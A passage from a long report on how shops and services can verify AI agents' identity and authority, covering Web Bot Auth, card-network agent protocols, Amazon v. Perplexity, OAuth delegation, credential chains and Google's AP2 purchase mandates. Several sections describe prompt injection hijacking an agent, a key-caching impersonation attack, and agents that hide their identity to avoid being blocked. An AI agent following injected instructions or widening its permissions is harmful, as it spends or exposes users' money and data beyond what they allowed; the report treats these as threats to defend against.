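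- **A signed payment container.** It is optional and carries payment data in a form that suits the shop's checkout.

If the user consents, the agent can also pass on her email address, phone number or loyalty number, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, a guide for developers. Another possible identifier is a Payment Account Reference, which stays the same for a card account even when a token replaces the card number. If the reference matches a card the user has kept on file for two years, and the shoes are going to her usual address, the shop has fairly good evidence of whose agent this is. An email address alone is much weaker evidence, because the signature can't show that the user supplied it.

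Visa's use of the word "authorized" could mislead a shop. Its developer guide says a merchant can confirm that the agent "is authorized for the specific action it is taking", and the possible actions it gives are browsing and payment. Visa's *From bot to buyer* lists whether the agent is "authorized to engage" as one of three core questions, but this question is about the agent's identity and origin. Neither phrase refers to the user's spending limit, so an agent whose user allowed $200 could still send a valid payment signature with the $260 order.

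Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, links recognition more closely to the payment. Mastercard registers each agent and issues payment tokens specific to it, so the network can trace a charge to that agent and cancel the token without replacing the user's card. If the shop's processor passes the information on, the shop learns that a registered agent is paying.

A token used at checkout comes too late to help the shop decide whether to let the agent browse or reserve the last pair in a size. It also doesn't show what the user asked for. Mastercard addresses that in a separate specification, Verifiable Intent. A token can carry a spending cap, but a $500 cap would allow the $260 charge, and the shop would see only that the payment had succeeded.

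### Agents that look like shoppers

These checks work only on agents that identify themselves. Most agent orders on Forter's network now come through stores' normal pages, where agents don't have to send a signature.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, for example, takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. A shop receives requests from the customer's own browser, under her own login. It can look for signs of automation, such as unusually regular clicks, but these can only suggest that a program is at work. The shop still wouldn't know which provider runs the program or what the user allowed.

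Signing would be awkward for an agent of this kind. A provider can't safely put its private key on every user's computer, because anyone could extract the key and sign as the provider. Its servers would have to sign each request instead. That seems feasible for Comet, whose assistant already depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the main obstacle is probably that Perplexity has little reason to do it.

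Shops can try to require identification by contract. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* summarizes Amazon's terms, under which an agent must identify itself in the User-Agent line, must not mimic human behavior, and must answer truthfully when asked on a page whether it is human. But the terms don't change the requests sent by an agent that ignores them, so a shop can't treat a missing signature as evidence that a person is shopping.

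### Impostors

An impostor can copy a well-known agent's User-Agent line in seconds. Web Bot Auth makes impersonation harder because the impostor would also need the provider's private key, but only if the shop checks the signature properly. The directory address in a request is only a claim until the shop confirms that the key published there matches the signature.

Meunier and Major describe a mistake that would let an attacker impersonate another provider. Suppose a shop saves the keys it has fetched and looks them up by fingerprint alone. An attacker sets up a website, publishes a key there and sends an honest signed request, so the shop saves the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives a famous provider's directory address. The shop finds the saved key, confirms that the signature is valid and attributes the request to the famous provider. That provider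 can't detect the fraud, because the shop never contacts its directory. The remedy is to save each key with the address that published it and to accept the key only for that address.

An impostor can pass the signature check by registering a domain one letter away from a known provider's and signing everything correctly, so the shop has to compare the whole address with the one it trusts. Someone who has stolen a provider's private key will also pass until the provider removes the matching public key from its directory and shops refresh their saved copies.

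### Providers that are not on the list

Small agent providers have the opposite problem. Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth so that a provider and a shop need no earlier relationship, and a student with a website can publish a key as easily as Google can. The shop can then verify the student's agent without knowing whether to trust it. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish a description of their agent, including its purpose and expected number of requests. This is useful to an honest shop dealing with an honest provider, but the provider writes the description, so it could be false.

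An approved list lets a shop rely on someone else's judgment, but it also gives whoever runs the list power over which agents can shop. The June draft mentions a public list as one way to distribute keys and identifies control over entry as the difficulty. Visa controls entry itself, so a small provider that hasn't passed its vetting gets no key, however careful its software is.

A shop could instead treat an unfamiliar signed agent like a new customer, accepting small orders at first and larger ones after those go through without disputes. But a provider with a bad record can abandon its address and set up another, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol doesn't try to prevent this. The opening limit therefore has to be low enough that a fraudster gains little by starting over. A low limit could work for a shop selling $180 shoes, but a jeweler would probably still want a list.

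### May a site refuse the user's agent?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading US test of whether a shop may turn away an agent that a customer sent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop sending agents about a year earlier, and Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. Ropes & Gray add that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

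Amazon had a helpful precedent in its case against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users voluntarily gave that party their passwords. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

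When the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, it distinguished *Power Ventures* because that defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on the platform, while Perplexity's had not. The court also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place.

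The case has since returned to the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, which relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. New facts about how Comet's assistant works could revive the anti-hacking claims. The Ninth Circuit decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the merits remain open.

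Amazon argues that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says have the same obligation toward restaurants. It also complains that agents bypass the personalization on its pages and worsen the customer's experience. Perplexity responded in a filing quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser". It also accuses Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and advertising, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Mozilla and the digital rights group EFF were among those who filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

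Amazon demands that agents identify themselves and that they leave when told to. The demand for identification is reasonable, since a shop that can't recognize an agent can't check what it is authorized to do. But the demand to leave gives providers a reason not to identify their agents. Perplexity had little to gain from a label that Amazon intended to use to block it, and other providers will presumably reason the same way about shops that turn agents away. A shop that wants signed requests will have to offer something in return, such as a faster checkout or fewer security challenges.

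For now, a site can refuse an agent if it can detect it. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon evidently found a way to recognize the agent, which a small shop might not be able to do. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Those conditions clearly bind the customers, but few retailers would want to sue them. It is less clear when the conditions bind an agent provider.

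The August ruling also gives providers a legal reason to build agents that work through the user's computer, the design that shops find hardest to recognize. Cooley warns that an agent runs a greater legal risk if its provider connects directly to a shop's servers.

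## Checking permissions when an agent asks for access or acts through other agents

A service that admits an agent still has to decide what the agent may do. Agents read mail, change bookings, sign documents for companies and negotiate with other firms' agents. Few of these acts have a price that software can compare with a limit, and mistakes can be hard to reverse. A mail service can't take back messages an agent has already read, whereas a shop can refund a $260 order.

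When a user gives an agent their password, the service can't give the agent less than the user's full access. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common, and it leaves gaps in accountability that matter most for payments and health records.

### How OAuth works for the service

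OAuth 2.0, an IETF standard from 2012, lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Suppose a user wants her agent to move one meeting. The calendar company runs an authorization server, which issues access tokens, and a resource server, which holds the calendar. The usual sequence is:

1. The agent provider registers its software with the calendar company and receives an identifier.
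2. When the agent needs access, the provider's software sends the user's browser to the authorization server with that identifier and the scope it wants. A scope is a short label for a kind of access, such as "calendar".
3. The user logs in on the calendar company's own page and approves the scope.
4. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the provider's software exchanges for an access token.
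5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The resource server checks that the authorization server issued the token for this service, that it hasn't expired, and that its scope covers the request.

The calendar company now knows that someone logged in as the user and approved this provider for this scope. That is better evidence than most shops get, because the user gave her approval directly to the company.

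Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An agent that carries one between tools and websites has many chances to leak it. NIST recommends an extension called DPoP, in which the program signs each request with a private key linked to the token, so a thief would need both the token and the key. DPoP doesn't help if someone takes control of the agent itself, because the agent can still sign requests with its key.

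### What a scope leaves out

The "calendar" scope lets the agent move the meeting, but also delete every other meeting. The company could offer separate scopes for reading and writing, but it is unlikely to define one for "move Thursday's meeting with Ana to Friday". If the agent cancels the user's dentist appointment instead, the request passes every check in step 5.

This was acceptable when the programs asking for access were conventional apps. A travel app that reads a calendar does roughly the same thing every time, and the company that runs the calendar can inspect the app before letting it register. An agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps, so its actions are harder to predict. A token can also outlast the task because, as South and colleagues point out, OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline. For example, an agent given calendar access to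 move one meeting may still have that access months later.

Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396, published in 2023) replace the label with a structured description of what the program wants to do. For the meeting, the description could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "calendar_change",
  "actions": ["move"],
  "identifier": "meeting-4821",
  "earliest": "2026-12-11T09:00",
  "latest": "2026-12-11T17:00"
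}
```

The authorization server shows the user these details in readable form and, if she approves, issues a token that carries them. The resource server can then reject a deletion, a change to another meeting or a move to Saturday. An airline could use the same format to let an agent change the date of one booking for a fee of at most $75.

The standard requires only the "type" field, suggests a few other common fields, and leaves each service to define the rest. An agent that deals with twenty airlines may therefore have to describe the same change in twenty different ways. Each airline also has to write code that compares every request with the details, which is considerably more work than checking for a label.

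Few users would fill in the fields themselves, so South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's plain instruction into structured rules, which the user then reviews. They recommend writing the rules mainly about resources, such as particular folders or accounts, because ordinary software can reliably enforce such rules. For example, a mail service can enforce "only messages from the hotel", but not "whatever you need to plan my trip". The review is a weak point because a user can easily miss a subtle mistranslation, especially when the rules are long.

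### Naming both the user and the agent

Even a detailed permission may not show who is acting. An ordinary access token usually identifies the user and the registered software, but the same software may carry out some requests at the user's direct command and others on an agent's initiative.

Token exchange (RFC 8693, published in 2020) can show whether a request comes from the user or from an agent acting for the user. The provider's software sends the authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent. The server checks whether this agent may act for this user and, if so, returns a new token whose "sub" field names the user and whose "act" field names the agent. The standard's term for this is delegation, as distinct from impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. With a delegation token, a mail service can record that the agent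 deleted a message on the user's behalf. It can also block agents from doing things that users may do themselves, such as changing the recovery address.

The "act" field contains little more than an identifier. South and colleagues would give the service more information by combining three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** is the kind that existing "log in with Google" buttons already use. An OpenID provider, a company that confirms people's identities to other services, issues it.
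- **The agent-ID token** describes the agent. It can include a unique identifier, the agent's capabilities and its known limitations.
- **The delegation token** states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It can also summarize the agent's goal and give an address where the service can check for withdrawal. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

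Before any of this, the user registers the agent with the OpenID provider. A service that receives the three tokens verifies the first two with that provider, confirms that the delegation token refers to exactly those two, checks the user's signature, and compares the request with the stated limits. The hashes stop an agent from attaching one user's permission to another user's identity.

The user's signature is the most valuable part of the design and probably the hardest to get. Few consumers have a signing key that an unfamiliar service could link to them. South and colleagues suggest that agent providers could act as OpenID providers, perhaps registering agents in the background. If a provider also signed the delegation token for its users, the service would again have to trust the provider's account of what the user allowed.

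South and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The user may have to sign in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider can see which services the agent visits. Verifiable credentials, signed statements that the agent presents directly to the service, would reduce this tracking, but OpenID has more mature tools for renewing and revoking permissions. Much of the groundwork for consumers is missing. NIST reports that the FIDO standards body is in the early stages of exploring ways to issue agents with authenticators linked to their users' identities.

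### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose a firm lets agent A spend up to $5,000 on office furniture. A asks agent B, which another company runs, to find chairs for up to $1,000. B orders $940 worth from a supplier that has never heard of A and has no contract with B's provider.

In the most direct arrangement, each party signs a credential that names the public key of the next. The firm's credential allows the holder of A's key to spend up to $5,000 on furniture before December 31 and to pass on part of that permission. A's credential allows the holder of B's key to spend up to $1,000 on chairs before December 20. B signs the order and sends all three documents to the supplier, which checks each link:

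| Link | Who signed? | What does it permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm to A | The key belongs to the firm, and the person who used it had the power to grant this permission | Furniture up to $5,000, with a right to pass on part of it |
| A to B | The signature matches the key named in the firm's credential | Nothing that A's own permission excludes |
| B to supplier | The signature matches the key named in A's credential | The $940 order for chairs fits B's permission |

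The supplier needs only a reliable way to recognize the firm's key and doesn't have to trust A or B, because every later key can be traced back to the firm's.

No link may widen the permission. If *P*<sub>A</sub> is the set of orders A may place and *P*<sub>B</sub> the set B may place, the supplier must confirm that *P*<sub>B</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>A</sub>, meaning that A could have placed any order B may place. If this holds at every link, the firm has allowed every order the last agent may place, however long the chain. If a link could widen the permission, A, or an attacker who had taken control of A through a prompt injection, could get around the $5,000 limit by issuing B a credential for $50,000 and letting B do the spending.

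The supplier has to compare every condition, not only the amount. If A's credential to B had run until March, B could have spent less than A but for longer. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) states the rule as an intersection of all the constraints, "never their union". Under this rule, the supplier would use the lowest amount, the earliest expiry date and only the goods that every link allows. It could also refuse the order, which seems wiser for a large one, because a credential that claims to grant more than its parent shows that something has gone wrong earlier in the chain.

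A smaller amount also doesn't give A the right to involve B at all. Under § 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. A firm may have chosen A because it vetted A's provider, and it may know nothing about B's. If the firm's credential doesn't mention passing the permission on, the supplier should treat the chain as broken at the second link. (Even a valid chain leaves open whether A has given the same $1,000 to several agents, which no single credential can show.)

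### Other ways to build the chain

Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, build the narrowing into the token itself. In simplified form, the firm's server holds a secret key *k* and uses a keyed hash *H*, which combines a key and a text into a short string that nobody can produce without the key:

- The server computes *s*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*k*, "at most $5,000") and gives A the text with *s*<sub>1</sub>.
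- A computes *s*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "at most $1,000") and gives B both texts with *s*<sub>2</sub>, but keeps *s*<sub>1</sub>.

B can add further restrictions in the same way. To remove the $1,000 limit, B would need *s*<sub>1</sub>, which it can't work out from *s*<sub>2</sub>. But only someone with *k* can verify the token, so the supplier has to send it to the firm's server to be checked.

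Token exchange also relies on the firm's server, which issues B a token. The token names the firm as the party B acts for and B as the current actor, with A nested as an earlier actor. RFC 8693 tells services to base their decision on the party represented and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The supplier therefore checks one token instead of three documents, but it depends on the server to have confirmed that A was allowed to involve B and that the permission narrowed when A passed it on. Transaction Tokens, a related draft standard, would carry details of the original authorization along a chain of calls. NIST describes this as a way to help ensure that permission narrows as it is passed on.

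All of these methods assume that A states B's limits in machine-readable form, but agents often give each other work in ordinary language. South and colleagues propose that B then reply with a structured version of the limits as it understands them, which A or the user approves and logs. If A writes "a few chairs, around a thousand dollars", B might reply with a maximum of $1,200, which A could correct. The supplier should ask for the approved version, because without approval B's interpretation is only its own claim.

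The supplier may be using an agent too, and B then needs the same assurance about that agent before relying on a discount it promises. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent processing a patient's claim. If only one side verified the other, an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit false claims, or the insurer's agent might reject genuine claims because it couldn't distinguish them from false ones.

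### Whether the person who delegated had the power

The supplier knows least about the first link in the chain, the firm's own signature. A company acts only through people, so somebody set up agent A and gave it $5,000. If that person was an intern with access to the purchasing software, the credentials can be valid even though the firm has authorized nothing.

When counterparties deal with a company's human representatives, they ask for a board resolution or a certified list of the officers who may sign a large contract. For a small contract they rely on apparent authority, since a company that makes someone its finance director leads outsiders to believe that she can approve ordinary bills. An agent's credential that states only the company's name and a spending limit provides neither kind of evidence.

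Blackburn and colleagues, all five of them executives at ChainIT, describe the Authority Protocol, which the company is developing. The protocol centers on an authority record, in which a company states who may act for it, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose approval. Each change to the record creates a new version. An agent has only the authority that a person named in the record grants it, and a separate document records who made the grant and under which version of the record.

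In the worked example, Acme's governing body allows Jane, the finance director, to approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, but payments above $25,000 need a second approver. She may delegate to a purchasing agent only the power to make payments to approved cloud-services vendors, up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. The agent may not delegate any of this power.

The agent can pay an established vendor's $3,800 invoice on its own. It can prepare a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, but Jane and the second approver must both approve it. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's limits. If the agent tried to pass $1,000 to another agent, as A did, the payment would fail.

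A payment goes through only if ten conditions hold. Four of them concern authority:

- The agent is the one that the company registered.
- Its authority is valid under the current record.
- Everyone whose approval the record requires has approved.
- The payment instruction has the same hash as the one that the company's rules and any approvers cleared.

The hash covers the payee, the account, the amount and other details, so if someone changes the vendor's bank account after Jane approves, her approval no longer counts. The other six conditions cover supporting evidence (such as sanctions checks), the company's compliance rules, its final decision, how recent the status information is, whether enough budget remains, and whether the single-use payment credential is unused.

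Blackburn and colleagues also require each approver to have independent authority for the payment, because approval "cannot cure a lack of authority". A supplier would be right to adopt this rule whether or not it uses the protocol, because a confirmation from someone at the buyer's company means little if that person couldn't have placed the order herself.

The paper reports no test results, so there is no evidence yet of how often the protocol would stop an unauthorized payment or block a proper one. It acknowledges that not all existing payment networks accept ChainIT's credentials. The supplier would also have to trust ChainIT to have identified Acme's real governing body. Someone still has to make that identification, but relying on a specialist may be an improvement for a small supplier that has no practical way to investigate Acme itself. The protocol also can't help when a properly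 authorized person approves a fraudulent invoice.

### Where limits get lost

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a November survey of research on access control, describes how a permission can lose its limits before it reaches the service. A user allows her agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the agent's software records this correctly. But the credential the software then obtains for the mail service reads only "send mail". When the agent also sends the summary to Bob, the mail service verifies the credential correctly and allows the message.

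Zhou and Zhang state this as another subset requirement. Every effect that the credentials and checks allow in practice must be one the user approved. A system that blocks some permitted acts still meets the requirement, though it prevents some useful work. The mail credential fails because it allows any recipient. A supplier can cause the same failure in the furniture chain if its ordering system converts "chairs up to $1,000" into a general permission to place orders.

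Even a precise permission can have a different effect when the tool behind it changes. If a document-editing service begins forwarding files to an outside company for processing, an agent that uses its permission to edit a file also exposes the contents to that company, even though the function's name and the request haven't changed. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of the data it reads and sends, so that software could compare the description with the permission. Somebody would have to keep the description up to date for it to remain useful.

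Agents can also mistake information for permission. In another of the survey's examples, a company directory gives Alice's address, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The directory helps the agent do something it already has permission to do, but following the document's instruction would go beyond that permission. Summaries make this distinction harder to preserve. If A tells B that "the $3,000 budget is approved", B can't tell whether a manager approved it or A read the figure in a vendor's brochure. A supplier that receives such a message should ask to see the approval.

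Researchers have built finer controls than most services use. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol both standardize how the parties authenticate, but according to Zhou and Zhang they support only coarse scopes. Some research systems issue narrower tokens by having a model match the task to a set of permissions, so the limits are only as accurate as the model's match. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agents need fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

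### NIST's project and the IETF drafts

In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation "on behalf of" someone, and how to link an agent's acts to a human's authorization. They proposed a project to build and document a working example from commercially available products, using OAuth and other existing standards.

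The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 10 conference session. The listing still describes the project as "planned". The NCCoE, which runs the project, has published a summary of the comments and accepts feedback on a rolling basis, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the draft project description as a future step. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) On October 27, NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post on design principles.

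On September 15, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). They should make a stolen token less useful, but they don't define how a token would express a permission such as "move one meeting."

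Token exchange and rich authorization requests are finished IETF standards, so a service can adopt them now. Much of the work aimed at agents is still in draft. WIMSE is an effort to identify programs that work across several systems. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *AIMS and agent identity*, another draft, AIMS, treats agents as such programs and proposes a reference model for giving them identities, credentials and limited access. An IETF draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless it is renewed, so a supplier that builds on one may have to rebuild.

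NIST's project will also leave out the supplier's main problem at first. Booth and colleagues limit the initial work to agents inside an enterprise, where the organization controls both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources, which include agent B from the supplier's point of view, to possible later stages.

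## Checking a signed purchase mandate at checkout

The payment industry is further along than NIST in dealing with outside agents, because a shop nearly always deals with an agent that another company runs. AP2, Google's open standard for purchases by agents, describes in detail how a shop can check what the user allowed. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, such as limited-run tickets it buys the moment they go on sale.

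AP2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection reliably, so every party has to treat the agent as a possible attacker. The agent may choose what to buy, but deterministic software has to check the mandate. A shop may let an AI sales assistant talk to the buyer's agent, but it must not let the assistant decide whether a mandate is valid.

AP2 divides the work among five roles:

- **The shopping agent** finds the product, fills the cart and presents the mandates.
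- **The trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves her limits. It can be part of the agent provider's app, a bank's app, a phone or a browser, but a language model may not run it.
- **The credential provider** holds the user's payment details and releases a payment token after checking the agent's mandate.
- **The merchant** signs the cart and checks that the agent may buy what is in it.
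- **The merchant's payment processor** checks that the payment belongs to that cart.

A company can fill several roles if it takes on the duties of each. A small shop can also have its processor or another technology company run its checks.

The user's permission comes in two parts. A checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, covers what the agent may buy and from whom. A payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network, covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. Each mandate is open while it only states limits, and closed once it specifies a single transaction.

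### From the user's approval to the charge

A purchase in the user's absence works like this:

1. The user describes what she wants. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays both, and the user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then produces signed versions. Each contains the agent's public key, and the payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate.
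3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent writes a closed version of each mandate for this cart and signs both with its own key. Both contain the hash of the signed cart.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token to the shop with the open and closed checkout mandates. The shop checks the mandates and asks its processor to charge the token.
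7. The processor checks that the payment mandate in the token refers to the same cart and the same open checkout mandate, then takes the payment.

The shop and the processor also return signed receipts.

The keys and hashes stop anyone from combining pieces of different purchases. Someone who steals an open mandate can't close it without the agent's private key. An agent can't use the payment approval for one cart to buy another, because the hashes would differ. It also can't lower the price in the cart, because that would invalidate the shop's signature.

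If the user is available at checkout, she can approve the finished cart and sign the closed mandates herself, so open mandates are unnecessary. AP2's documentation acknowledges that an ordinary checkout can often do the same job in that case. Mandates are most useful when the user is not available to approve the final purchase.

### Who signs for the user

In step 2, the signature on the open mandates can come from the user's own key or from her agent provider, and the shop learns something different in each case.

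To have a mandate signed with her own key, the user first needs a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, such as a bank. The credential is linked to a private key on her phone or in her wallet app. The shop relies on the issuer to ensure that the trusted surface asks for her consent before it signs. The shop doesn't need a relationship with the agent provider, and the user can authorize any number of agents with one credential.

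Otherwise the agent provider shows the user the limits on its own trusted surface, gets her approval and signs with the provider's key. This is simpler, because the user needs no credential beforehand. But the shop must decide separately whether to trust each provider, which brings back the problem of lists that exclude small providers. The provider also has to prevent the agent from using the signing key, because otherwise the agent could write its own limits and the shop would have no way to tell.

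The difference could matter in a dispute, since a mandate signed by the provider raises the doubts about apparent authority discussed earlier.

The user's own key is therefore better evidence, but probably few users have a suitable credential yet. AP2's sample request asks for a credential type from EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards. EMVCo (2026) published a draft of the data structure for this Digital Payment Credential only on June 23, 2026. The European Union's digital identity wallets are another possible source. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, and a project called WE BUILD regard those wallets as part of the basis for trusting shopping agents.

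### A $199 pair of shoes

AP2's documentation includes an example purchase that closely resembles the shoe order in this report. The user has approved one pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" sneakers, women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate sets a maximum of 20000 cents, or $200, and names the same shop as the only permitted payee. Both open mandates take effect at 02:12:37 UTC on April 28, 2026, and expire one hour later. The agent finds the shoes for $199.

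The shop receives the open and closed checkout mandates and checks them as follows:

1. **The first signature.** The open mandate carries a signature from a key labeled "agent-provider-key-1", so this example relies on the agent provider. The shop checks that it trusts the provider and that the signature is valid.
2. **The agent's signature.** The key that signed the closed mandate must match the public key named in the open one. The closed mandate must also contain a hash of the open one, which ties it to these limits.
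3. **The time.** The agent signed the closed checkout mandate 19 seconds after the open one took effect, well within the hour.
4. **The cart.** The shop computes the hash of the cart it last signed and compares it with the hash in the closed mandate.
5. **The merchant.** Demo Merchant is on the list of allowed merchants.
6. **The items.** The cart holds one unit of the one product code on the list.

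The order passes. The credential provider runs the same kind of checks on the signatures and times in the payment mandates, then confirms that the payee is allowed, the currency is US dollars, and the amount, 19900, is between 0 and 20000. Finally, the processor checks that the closed payment mandate contains the hash of the signed cart and that the open one contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, both of which it gets from the shop.

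In this example, the shop sees the names of the permitted shoes and merchant because the agent reveals them. An open mandate can store each list entry as a hash of the entry combined with a random value. The agent discloses the entry and the random value only when a verifier needs them, and the verifier recomputes the hash. If the user had allowed three shops, each could confirm that it was on the list without learning the names of the other two. The agent can't widen its permission by hiding entries, because a shop that doesn't see its own entry must refuse.

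### Matching the cart to the list

The item check is harder when the user allows alternatives. Suppose she asks for one pair of shoes in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with the red shoes and the socks passes, but one with red shoes, blue shoes and socks fails, as does one with only the shoes.

In general, let requirement *i* ask for *q*<sub>i</sub> units from a set of acceptable products *A*<sub>i</sub>, and let the cart contain *c*<sub>j</sub> units of product *j*. The cart passes if the shop can find whole numbers *x*<sub>ij</sub> ≥ 0, the units of product *j* that it counts toward requirement *i*, such that:

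- *x*<sub>ij</sub> = 0 unless product *j* is in *A*<sub>i</sub>
- for each requirement, Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub>
- for each product, Σ<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>ij</sub> = *c*<sub>j</sub>

The documentation suggests treating the matching of cart items to requirements as a maximum-flow problem, a standard computing task. Going down the list and taking the first match can give the wrong answer. For example, one requirement might accept red or blue shoes, another only red, and the cart might hold one pair of each. Software that counts the red pair toward the first requirement has only the blue pair left for the second, so it refuses a valid order.

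The last condition also means that every item in the cart must count toward some requirement. If the agent adds a $1 pair of laces to the $199 shoes, the order fails even though the total is exactly $200. It also fails if the agent adds an optional service plan that the shop lists as an item, so the software check blocks the kind of add-on that caused trouble for the nursing home in *Koricic*.

The drawback of this precision is that a request like "comfortable running shoes in size 9" has to be turned into a list of product identifiers, often the shop's stock codes, before the user signs. If she wants to allow several shops, the list may need each shop's code for the same shoe. If a shop is unsure whether it can meet a vague request, AP2 lets it bring the user back to confirm.

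### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the example show which party would stop a bad order:

| Change to the order | The shop | The credential provider |
|---|---|---|
| A different shoe, also $199 | Refuses, because the product is not on the list | Approves, because it does not see the item |
| The same shoe from another shop | Refuses, because that shop is not on the list | Refuses, because the payee is not on the list |
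| A total of $209 | Finds nothing wrong | Refuses, because 20900 is more than 20000 |
| An order 75 minutes after the user's approval | Refuses, because the checkout mandate has expired | Refuses, because the payment mandate has expired |

The credential provider normally acts first, since the agent needs a token before it can pay. It would reject an order from another shop, an order for $209 or a late order. But an agent ordering the wrong shoe would still have a working payment token when it reached the shop. If the shop doesn't check the item, nobody else will, because the processor sees only hashes of the cart and the open checkout mandate. The shop therefore can't treat a valid token as evidence that the user allowed these shoes.

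The $209 order could be the same $199 pair with $10 for delivery. AP2 applies the limit to the amount of the payment, so delivery and tax count. For software, at least, the earlier order for $189 shoes with $14 delivery therefore breaks a $200 limit. Whether the user understood this when she approved the limit depends on how clearly the trusted surface presented it.

The table also holds only if the agent tells the credential provider the true total. If the agent writes $199 in the payment mandate for a $209 cart, the credential provider would approve, because it can't see the cart. The processor should find the discrepancy when the shop asks it to charge $209, but AP2 describes the processor's duty only in general terms, as checking that the payment credential "is appropriately scoped to the Checkout". A shop should ask its processor whether that includes comparing the amounts.

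A mandate might not have an expiry date, despite what the example suggests. AP2 recommends but does not require giving an open mandate the shortest life that lets the agent finish its task, and its tables list the expiry field as optional for closed mandates. A shop may want to refuse any open mandate that has no expiry date, or at least refuse those that are several months old.

If a mandate contains a kind of limit that the shop's software doesn't recognize, AP2 requires the shop to treat that limit as failed. This is the right default, because ignoring unfamiliar limits would be much like discarding the mandate unread. The shop reports an "unresolved constraint", and the agent can ask the user to approve the cart directly. A shop that doesn't support mandates sends a different error message, and the purchase can continue through an ordinary checkout.

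### The limit the shop doesn't see

The shop in this example never learns that the user's maximum was $200. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on merchants and items but not on price. Anyone may define other types of limit, but a shop must refuse a mandate that contains a type it doesn't support.

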